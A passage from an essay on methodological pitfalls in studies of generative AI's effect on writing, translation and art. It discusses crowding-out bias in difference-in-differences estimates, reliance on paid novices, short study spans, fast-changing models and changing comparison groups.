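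Competition can make AI look more inspiring than it is. Suppose AI users go from 10 works a year to 11, while non-users, discouraged by the competition, go from 10 to 9. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 1 − (−1) = 2 extra works per user, but AI led each user to make only one more. The other comes from the crowding out of non-users.

The bias is different when researchers measure losses by comparing a more exposed group with a less exposed one. If AI also harms the less exposed group, as it may have harmed comic artists on Pixiv, the estimated loss is too small.

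### Paid novices in place of professionals

Most experiments on AI and writing recruit students or people from paid research sites, so their results probably exaggerate how much AI improves a professional's work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 models. The gains from more powerful models were four times as large for the less skilled translators, and the difference in gains between beginners and professionals may be even larger.

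The choice of judges can add to the bias. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment were harder on ordinary chatbots' prose than lay readers were. The Venice readers came from Prolific, so an editor might have seen less improvement. But lay readers may be better judges of what will sell to a general audience.

Paying participants can also bias the results. The Venice students earned an average of €8. Some were paid according to their score, some only if they beat three others, and some by a lottery that ignored quality. The payment scheme made no detectable difference to their scores or to how they used AI. But a few euros are a weaker incentive than a reputation. A novelist might keep much less of an AI's text than a student would, and a copywriter with a deadline might keep more, so the direction of this bias depends on the profession. Paying everyone to write, however,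 will always hide any pieces that people would have started only because of AI.

### Short time spans

Short studies can underestimate the benefits of generative AI if people need months to learn a tool. When artists adopted image generators, their pictures became more popular only after several months. Short studies can also overestimate the benefits if enthusiasm fades or skills slowly decline. In markets, they probably underestimate crowding out, because authors can take years to react to falling sales.

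A single experience with AI can also change how people work later. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a field experiment that gave scientists AI feedback on their manuscripts. The scientists revised their manuscripts substantially and later used AI tools more. A study that measured only the revisions would have missed the increase in AI use.

### Changing models

Findings about older models can become outdated quickly. In Merali's experiment, using a model trained with ten times as much computing power made translators 12.3% faster and raised the grades for their work by 0.18 standard deviations. A later paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), studied consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The quality of AI's work alone rose with computing power, but the quality of people's work with AI did not.

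If creative writing resembles translation, older experiments underestimate how much AI can now improve a person's work. If it resembles consulting, those experiments may still be a fair guide to the quality of assisted work, but they underestimate how well AI can do the whole job. Either way, they probably make substitution look less likely than it is today.

In the Amazon data, books with AI text got about 35% fewer ratings than other books by the same author in 2023, and 29% fewer in 2025. Authors who had already published more AI books did not do detectably better, so Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the improvement to the technology rather than to practice. They estimate that AI books added 0.4% to the value readers got from new books in 2023 and 7% in 2025.

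The people in the comparison group are also changing. In 2023, most people in a group without AI were working as they always had. Today the group may include many who have used AI every day for years, and some of them may struggle without it. An experiment that takes AI away from them will make AI look more helpful than it would be to someone who had never used it.
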